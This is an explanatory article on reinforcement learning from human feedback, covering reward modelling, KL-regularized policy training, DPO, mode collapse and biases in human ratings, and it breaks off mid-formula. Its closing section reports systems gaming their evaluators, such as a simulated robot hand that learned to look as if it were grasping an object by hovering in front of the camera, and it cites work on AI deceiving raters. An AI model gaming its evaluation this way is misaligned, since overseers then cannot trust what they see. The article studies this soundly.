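# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its failure modes and the problem of global consistency

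## How human feedback trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. In the standard version, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict those picks. Further training pushes the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly.

Language models need such a method because they start by learning to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This gives them a great deal of knowledge, but nothing ties it to what a user wants. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the trouble with plain imitation: developers may want a model to contain the fact that half of all people hold some misconception, but they do not want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. Nobody knows how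 to write a formula for the part of the text worth imitating, but people can often recognize it. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and writing a better one takes some effort, but most readers could pick a favorite in seconds.

### Origins

The idea of inferring what people want from their choices is much older than machine learning. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory, a branch of economics that infers an actor's goals from its behavior. Lambert adds two mathematical sources. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences obey a few axioms, a single numerical scale can represent all of them. In 1952 the statisticians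 Bradley and Terry published a model that turns pairwise comparisons into scores. RLHF relies on both, although Lambert thinks real preferences violate essentially all of the axioms, since they drift over time and change with the framing of the question.

The modern method dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving the agents the true score (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that better fit a short description of the task. Each pick took three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned to predict the picks, and the agents trained on its predictions.

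Agents of this kind practice for hundreds or thousands of hours, so having a person grade every move would have been impractical. With this method, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' activity, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, though the researchers saw no obvious way to write a scoring rule for one by hand.

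Researchers then applied the method to text. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method improved machine-written summaries in 2020 and was central to InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI described in 2022.

### Collecting comparisons

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the new model on example prompts with good answers so that it at least replies in the right form. Here, "base model" means this fine-tuned model before preference training. The base model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and a rater compares them.

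The ways of collecting preferences vary. Lambert reports that raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one answer. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side, and many products collect only a thumbs up or thumbs down. For training, almost everyone reduces a graded comparison to a winner and a loser, which discards how much better the rater found the winning answer.

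Developers also buy this data from vendors. Lambert describes a typical contract as worth about 500,000 dollars and covering several batches. Much of the early work is thrown out while the buyer and vendor agree on what they mean. The buyer writes detailed instructions for the raters, which outsiders normally never see. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, one of the first public examples, contain pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. The "human preferences" in such a dataset therefore come mostly from paid people following a company's instructions, and they differ from what people in general like.

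### Fitting the reward model

The second step turns a pile of winners and losers into a score for any answer. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, written r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. To connect scores with picks, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

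$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, so the data determine rewards only up to an added constant for each prompt.

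Training adjusts the scores so that the picks raters actually made become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing a loss, averaged over all comparisons, in which y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Each comparison widens or narrows the gap between the two scores, and an unexpected pick changes it more than an expected one. When many raters compare the same pair, these changes cancel out once the predicted split matches the real one. A gap of 1 therefore corresponds to a 73–27 split among raters, a gap of 2.2 to a 90–10 split, and a gap of zero to an even split.

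Real raters fit this curve imperfectly. According to the formula, mistakes should vanish as the gap grows, but people misclick and lose concentration even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answered at random.

### Training the policy

In the third step the language model itself changes. Researchers call the model in training the policy, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The goal is high reward without straying far from the base model, written π₀:

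$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each answer the policy gives, we divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the base model. The penalty is the average logarithm of this ratio, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. A larger weight β keeps the policy closer to the base model.

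Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it has seen, so its scores may be unreliable if the policy starts producing other kinds of text. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer to each prompt.

A language model produces text as discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply backpropagate the reward through the answer. They use reinforcement learning instead. The policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), then subtracts the KL penalty from the scores and makes the better-scoring answers more probable.

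The objective has an exact solution, which is worth knowing because it shows what the training aims at:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then uses Z(x) to rescale the results so that the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Computing Z(x) exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so developers train the model toward the solution instead of calculating it directly.

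If answers A and B, with rewards 2 and 1, are the only possible answers and the base model gives each half the time, then at β = 1 the formula multiplies A's probability by e² (about 7.39) and B's by e (about 2.72), and the trained policy picks A 73% of the time. At β = 0.5 the rewards count double, so the multipliers become e⁴ and e², and A's share rises to 88%. At β = 0.1 the policy gives B about once in 22,000 tries.

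The best policy at β = 1 still gives the worse answer about a quarter of the time because the penalty for always giving A outweighs the extra reward. Leaving the base model unchanged earns an average reward of 1.5 with no penalty. Always giving A earns a reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 0.69, for a net of 1.31, which is lower than the base model's 1.5. Giving A 73% of the time earns 1.73 and incurs a penalty of 0.11, for a net of 1.62, the highest total available.

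The example also shows that when the base model gives both responses equal probability, the policy at β = 1 reproduces the raters' split of 73% to 27%. Any smaller β exaggerates the majority, and at β = 0.1 the policy almost never produces the response that 27% of the raters preferred.

The trained policy also depends on the base model's probabilities. If the base model gave A only 10% of the time, the trained policy would pick A 23% of the time at β = 1 and 45% at β = 0.5, both less than half even though most raters prefer A. Preference training reweights what the base model already does, so an answer that the base model almost never gives becomes common only if its reward is large or β is small.

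Developers repeat the three steps rather than running them once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production systems in which teams keep updating the comparisons, reward models and safety policies, so RLHF is closer to a continuing process than to a single algorithm. Repetition also has a technical purpose, since Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that gathering new comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

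### Variations on the recipe

**Best-of-N selection** leaves the language model unchanged. The developer draws N answers from it, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. In the running example, the base model produces A half the time, and A is returned whenever at least one of the N draws is an A. This happens 75% of the time for N = 2 and 94% for N = 4. Only the ranking matters, so A would be returned just as often if its score were higher by only a hundredth of a point. Generating each reply takes N times as much computation.

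**Direct preference optimization** (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution above also works in reverse: given a trained policy and its base model, one can solve for the reward that would have produced that policy. The reward of an answer equals β log(π/π₀), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels, along with the intractable Z(x). What remains is a loss that involves nothing except the policy, the base model and the comparisons:

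$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The running example confirms the algebra. At β = 1, the policy gives A with probability 0.73 and B with 0.27, against 0.5 each for the base model. The log ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, and they differ by 1, the original gap in reward. Developers can train on this loss with ordinary supervised methods and a fixed set of comparisons. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and responding in single-turn dialogue. DPO mainly changes the procedure rather than the goal, since it keeps the same assumption about raters and the same KL penalty.

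**AI feedback** replaces the human rater with a language model, which is much cheaper. The model receives the prompt, two answers and a written principle or rubric, and picks an answer. Its choice is then used in training just as a human's would be. People still decide what "better" means, but they do so by writing the principles instead of judging each pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* raises the concern that the labels may carry over the judging model's biases.

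**Verifiable rewards** replace judgment on tasks that a program can check. The program tests whether a math answer matches the known one, whether code passes its tests or whether a proof checker accepts a proof, and the result serves as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible. Such checks are nearly free and return the same score every time, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. The book concedes that most open-ended helpfulness cannot be checked this way. Preference data is therefore still used for tasks such as setting tone, giving advice and handling contested questions, on which raters can reasonably disagree.

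### Human preference data in current models

Leading laboratories still collect human preferences, but their documents give little idea of how much the data matters. Anthropic, the most explicit of them, states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing." Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text, but does not specify whether people or models expressed those preferences. Anthropic also trains on synthetic data and on feedback that users submit through thumbs buttons.

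The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which describes a model that Google DeepMind has since replaced, divides post-training data into instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Post-training means everything after the initial training on text.

OpenAI is vaguer. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions interactions with users of ChatGPT and Codex, synthetic data, and data that vendors and experienced professionals create, but not preference data. We can't conclude much from this omission, because the form covers where data came from and has no question about training methods. OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.6 also refers to information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate," which could easily include comparisons.

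Comparisons of chat answers now appear to make up a smaller share of training. In a post on misbehaving AI agents that MarketNews reprinted, Anthropic's researchers say that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was standard chat-based RLHF data, with no examples of a model using tools as an agent. They now largely blame the agents' bad behavior on the pretrained model, which that training failed to correct. Anthropic (2026) describes the goal of post-training as an effective assistant whose behavior matches the values in Claude's constitution, a written document. NVIDIA says the reinforcement learning stage for its open Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model covers mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. A program can check much of that work.

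The term RLHF now covers some training for which developers collect no new human labels. For example, in the RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, the developers ran reinforcement learning against an existing open reward model. They took the prompts from a public dataset of human comparisons but did not use the comparisons during training.

The presence of preference data in training also does not show that it shaped a given behavior. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported applying only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to a model that had just finished pretraining. Most of the safety-relevant properties the team looked at seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the researchers, who warned against extending it to other model families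 or to future versions of Gemini. It is still a good reason to be cautious about attributing everything a finished chatbot does to RLHF.

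## What preference training does well, and its cost in variety

Preference training mainly changes how often a model gives each of the answers it could already produce. A good answer that the base model gave one time in ten can become the usual one.

Steering a model differs from adding knowledge or changing what it treats as true. If a model's training data never included the population of some village, a rater's choice between two wrong guesses cannot supply the figure. A model may also stop repeating a popular misconception when someone asks about it directly, yet still rely on it when drawing up a travel plan. These distinctions blur in practice because training changes the same weights that produce every other answer, but raters see only the answers they are asked to compare.

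*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested versions of Olmo 3, an open model family with public checkpoints from each stage of training, on a set of grade-school math problems. The pretrained model solved 56% of them on one attempt, and the finished reasoning version solved 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, every version solved between 94% and 97%. The pretrained model could already produce correct answers to most of the problems, and later training, only part of which used preferences, made those answers reliable.

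### Why comparisons work

People can often recognize a good answer even when they can't write a formula for it. Casper and colleagues add that recognizing a good answer is also easier than demonstrating one. Both are true of summaries. ROUGE, the usual automatic score, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, and it correlates poorly with human judgments of quality.

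Imitating human summaries has problems too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that the standard imitation objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly odd synonym. It also rewards a model for reproducing the bad examples in the dataset. Comparing summaries avoids both problems, because a rater can penalize the invented fact and ignore the synonym. Raters can also prefer a summary better than any they would have written.

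### The founding results

Stiennon and colleagues tested this on Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries and used them to train language models with RLHF. Raters preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

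Part of the gain came from length, since the trained models wrote longer summaries and raters tended to like the extra coverage. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the larger 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The same model wrote good summaries of news articles, though it had been trained to summarize only Reddit posts.

Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to nearly everything that OpenAI's customers asked for. To train the new model, InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, four to nine at a time. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred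 InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

Raters who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had learned more than the tastes of its own raters. It also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarization, where the answer should draw only on the text supplied. But the model that raters preferred was not always more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the small InstructGPT model that raters had favored did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

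Much of the gain from preference training came from drawing out abilities the model already had. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting.

Recent training recipes still use preference data, and the answers in it don't have to be good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are weak. The experiments used up to 264,806 such pairs and tested the resulting models on eleven benchmarks. The reported gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers kept the best of five random seeds, a common practice in this work. Olmo 3's developers later used about 200,000 pairs of this kind to train its reasoning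 version.

Karouzos and colleagues used a language model to judge stories written by Olmo 3 models. It chose the finished models' stories over the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Versions that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference data, won only about half of their comparisons. The skipped stages matter for fiction, but the experiment does not separate the effect of preference data from that of supervised fine-tuning.

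### Better on new tasks, less varied on each

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-16 selection on models with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 in place of human judges. It tested each method on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input.

RLHF performed better than supervised fine-tuning in every test, but generalization is measured by how much performance drops on unfamiliar input. When models trained on Reddit posts summarized news articles, performance dropped by about the same amount for all three methods. RLHF's performance dropped much less only on the hardest shift, to instructions that required several connected steps. This case still matters because real users send many requests unlike anything in the training data.

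Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that supervised training can pull a model away from what it already did well, because it spreads the model's probability over every kind of answer in the examples. On this account, reinforcement learning can raise the probability of a few high-reward answers and leave the rest of the model's knowledge largely unchanged.

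Kirk and colleagues tested for lost variety by drawing 16 short summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike, in both wording and meaning, than the supervised model's. A third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on instruction following also found no meaningful difference, though the researchers suspected that their measures worked badly on long answers.

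Later work finds the loss on many more tasks, but often puts it at an earlier stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of meaning across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's:

| Olmo 3 version | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in preference training (DPO) | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
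| Instruction following | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety when it was trained to imitate the output of just two other models, so preference training had little left to remove. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, produce output that is more varied than the human text it is supposed to match.

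Some of the loss in variety is harmless, because a model also becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that when they counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one coding benchmark, but 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions. Stories and contested questions have no single correct answer, so narrowing is harder to defend there.

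### Why variety falls

A small β exaggerates the majority's preferences, so even a mildly preferred response can come to dominate the output. Suppose the base model has 20 equally likely opening lines for a story, and one of them scores 0.25 higher than the rest. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would pick that line over any other only 56% of the time. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, that line's share of the output rises from 5% to 89%.

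Researchers call this concentration on one or a few answers **mode collapse**. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself causes mode collapse, whatever the training algorithm. Even if all 20 lines earned the same reward, the formula would keep them in the base model's proportions, so a line that was rare before training would stay rare.

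Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add a cause that lies in the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency the researchers call **typicality bias**. They use the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and write the learned reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality (leaving out a term that does not affect the choice between answers):

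$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y\mid x)$$

Substituting this into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The typicality bonus raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one, which makes common answers more common. For example, a base model might produce three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and typicality alone raises the most common joke's share to 66%. If α is five times β, that share rises to 95%.

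To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct and checked whether the more typical answer got a higher score for helpfulness. It tended to score higher, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which model measured typicality. These estimates use log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula, which uses the whole answer. The test is limited because it matches answers only on correctness, which is one part of quality. Conventional phrasing may be easier to follow, in which case some of the measured "bias" is a reasonable judgment that the answer is more helpful. Where the bias is real, collecting more comparisons from the same sort of raters will not remove it.

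Raters' taste can't explain every cliché, either. One model often wrote stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

According to the formula, a larger β should pull the policy back toward the base model and restore some of its variety. When Kirk and colleagues raised this penalty, the summaries got worse, as expected, but they also became less varied. Real training only approximates the exact solution, so the path it takes may matter. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing average reward concentrates probability on a few outcomes during learning, even with a bonus for variety. That could explain why a larger penalty failed to restore variety,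 but not why it reduced it.

Much of the missing variety is still in the model. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety in creative writing by changing the prompt, for example by asking for five jokes with a probability for each instead of one joke. When asked directly for a US state, models kept naming California and Texas, but the probabilities they wrote out on request were close to the states' frequencies in a large body of web text. Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic about fixes after training, but the one they tested, switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning, is very different from changing the prompt.

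### A neutral answer to one political question

Suppose developers want a chatbot to sound neutral on whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Raters repeatedly pick the answer that sets out both sides, and after training the chatbot gives a balanced answer nearly every time. The effect of this training on its answers to other questions is much less clear.

The same chatbot might still use one side's estimate of job losses when a café owner asks for help with a budget, or give higher marks to student essays that favor a raise. Raters never compared answers to those prompts. The balanced answer also doesn't show what the model believes. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer, which they could not infer. They instead measured whether its statements were true, and a neutral answer about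 what the government should do contains few claims to check.

Steering can spread beyond the topics used in training, though. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models then favored that side on questions about work and family, which the training had not covered, and also when they answered in their own words. But this training promoted the same value with many questions across five areas of life, and a single question about wages is a far weaker signal. The chatbot could learn to present both sides of any political dispute, or only of disputes about wages, and the raters' picks would be equally consistent with either.

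A model's answers on other political topics also depend on the rest of its training data. *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that supervised fine-tuning largely sets the values a model expresses. Widely used preference datasets then change those values little, because the winning and losing answers tend to express similar ones, but pairs built to differ sharply in values can override the earlier training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the share of Democratic-leaning examples in the training data and found that an unbalanced mixture amplified the lean. A model could therefore give a carefully neutral answer on the minimum wage and still lean strongly on taxes or immigration.

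The chatbot's usual answer also doesn't show what else it can say. As Dierking and colleagues trained their models harder toward one side, the models became worse at taking the other side, even when explicitly told to. In most of these failures, the model also failed to recognize which answer matched the requested view. In one model, a little extra training on recognition alone raised both abilities from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers mostly stayed the same. Part of this recovery may have occurred because the recognition prompts resembled the prompts that asked the model to take a side, but its speed suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the opposing view without erasing it.

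## Errors in human ratings: noise, bias and work that cannot be checked

Preference training treats each rater's choice as evidence of which answer is better, but raters choose wrongly for different reasons. Some errors are random noise, such as those caused by a misclick or a lapse of attention. Others come from a consistent bias, such as favoring longer answers. Sometimes raters can't see something that matters, such as a file that an agent deleted in the background, or they see everything and still can't tell whether the work is right.

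In 2023 Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could deal with, and fundamental ones, which could be overcome only by a method that is no longer RLHF. They considered raters' careless mistakes tractable because employers can improve working conditions and check quality. They classed raters' inability to judge very difficult work as fundamental, along with the fact that answers can mislead raters. They describe the line between the two groups as soft. Their judgments about which rater errors are fundamental have mostly held up, but some of the errors they called tractable now look harder to fix than they suggested.

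### Why more data cures only noise

If raters comparing a correct answer with a wrong one pick the correct one 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favor of the correct answer. More careful raters who picked it 90% of the time would have produced a gap of 2.2. Noise shrinks the gap, but the correct answer still scores higher.

Now suppose the wrong answer is longer, and raters pick it 55% of the time. The fitted gap is 0.20 in favor of the wrong answer, and further comparisons will only pin that number down more precisely. The table gives the chance that a majority of independent comparisons points each way:

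| Comparisons | Majority favors the correct answer (raters pick it 70% of the time) | Majority favors the longer, wrong answer (raters pick it 55% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 11 | 92% | 63% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

With 11 biased comparisons, developers still have a 37% chance of learning the right lesson by luck. With a thousand they have almost none.

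A small β then magnifies this preference. At β = 0.05, a policy that started out giving each answer half the time would end up giving the longer, wrong answer 98% of the time.

Real datasets rarely contain a thousand comparisons of the same pair, so the reward model learns from features that predict raters' choices across many prompts. One rater's misclick on one prompt usually has little effect, because it doesn't help predict choices on other prompts. But if raters favor longer responses on thousands of prompts, the reward model tends to learn that preference.

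### What agreement between raters shows

Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates from three well-known RLHF projects, some between pairs of raters and some between raters and researchers. The rates ranged from 63% to 77%. If every pair of answers were equally hard and raters erred independently, each rater would have picked the more popular answer about 75% to 87% of the time.

Agreement rates between raters can't separate bias from noise, which more data can fix. Two raters who both like long answers will agree with each other and may both be wrong. Raters can also disagree without either making a mistake because they want different things, which is a separate problem for a single reward score.

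Agreement between raters also depends on what they have to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 pieces of text, mostly machine-written. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Factual errors take longer to check than refusals because raters have to look up the claims.

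A different group of raters gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered that score the most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. The score used in training therefore most strongly reflects what raters can easily see. Pay can make this worse. Casper and colleagues note that raters often earn a fixed amount per example, which rewards cutting corners.

### Length

The 55% example is close to a real case. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longer answer won 55.7% of the comparisons behind WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering system. The figure was 59.6% in a dataset based on Stack Exchange votes and 63.1% in a synthetic one. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so these figures alone don't show that anyone made a mistake.

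The effect of training is more worrying. On the WebGPT data, RLHF raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230, and the reward rose too. Most of the gain in reward came from the added length. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain remained, though the exact figure is uncertain because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% remained.

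A slight lean toward length in the data can dominate what a reward model learns, because length is much easier to learn from such data than real quality. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training comparison and found that it stayed near zero for most of them. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to follow length.

The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one based only on length. AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the untrained model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may also favor longer answers, but the length-trained model's answers averaged only 118 tokens, so this bias can't be the whole explanation.

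Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. On the Stack Exchange data, it produced shorter answers that the judges preferred to those from standard RLHF. On WebGPT, it removed the link between length and reward, but the reward model then predicted raters' picks only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Without length to go on, the model had apparently learned little from those comparisons.

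### Confident tone

To test whether tone hides mistakes, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 examples themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more, so their bias reversed the order. The researchers admit that their own labels aren't a neutral standard, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the reversal.

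Reward models also learn to favor answers that express confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another. The reward models consistently favored the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was good or bad. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, language models trained with RLHF or DPO mostly gave numbers near the top, while the same models before preference training used more of the scale.

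Leng and colleagues also tried two repairs. One trains the reward model to reward high confidence on the answers raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and scores each answer with its confidence statement removed. Answers that score above the recent average then get a bonus for confidence, and the rest get a penalty for it. Both repairs brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy without reducing the models' overall accuracy. But neither uses an outside answer key, so if the ratings favor a wrong answer, both will teach the model to be confident in it.

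### Have newer reward models fixed this?

Efforts to remove reward models' bias toward long answers succeed only partly, and sometimes they overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. The researchers took correct solutions to grade-school math problems and had a model pad them from about 170 words to nearly 480. Padding should not change how often a reward model prefers a correct solution to a wrong one. An older model favored the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for long answers, penalized padding so heavily that they could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

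All five were still biased toward confidence. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure." When the correct answer began that way, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases by finding and deleting the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to each one. This worked for biases involving length, hedging and the order of answers, with no significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. Sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models seem too entangled with the rest of the model's internal activity for this method to remove.

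Evidence on formatting is thinner. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct for paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!" *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test of pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times longer and had at least as much formatting, so a reward model that only counts words and bullet points will fail it.

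A reward model can also pass every such test and still train a bad policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a small language model. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia, though multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the shift. Length and confidence both correlate with high reward, and penalizing length pushed training toward confidence.

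This is one experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model, but the researchers also prove a more general point. Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the trained policy writes different ones. On the fixed set, a fix that removes the bias can look identical to one that only moves it, even to a judge who knows the true quality of every answer. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to tell the two apart. The remedy is to train a policy against the repaired reward model, or use the model for best-of-N selection, and then measure several biases at once in the resulting answers.

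Casper and colleagues classed rater mistakes due to haste and human bias as tractable, though they conceded that this was a marginal case. Three years later, each bias is tractable on its own, but the whole set is much less so.

### Work that raters cannot see

Even careful, unbiased raters make mistakes if they can't see what happened. In an early experiment, researchers used feedback from raters watching on a flat screen to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, because from that angle it looked like it was grasping the object.

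Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics of such cases. They assume that the rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B about which sequence of events s′ produced it. The rater then scores the sequence by its expected value under that belief. If G is the true value, RLHF trains on

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

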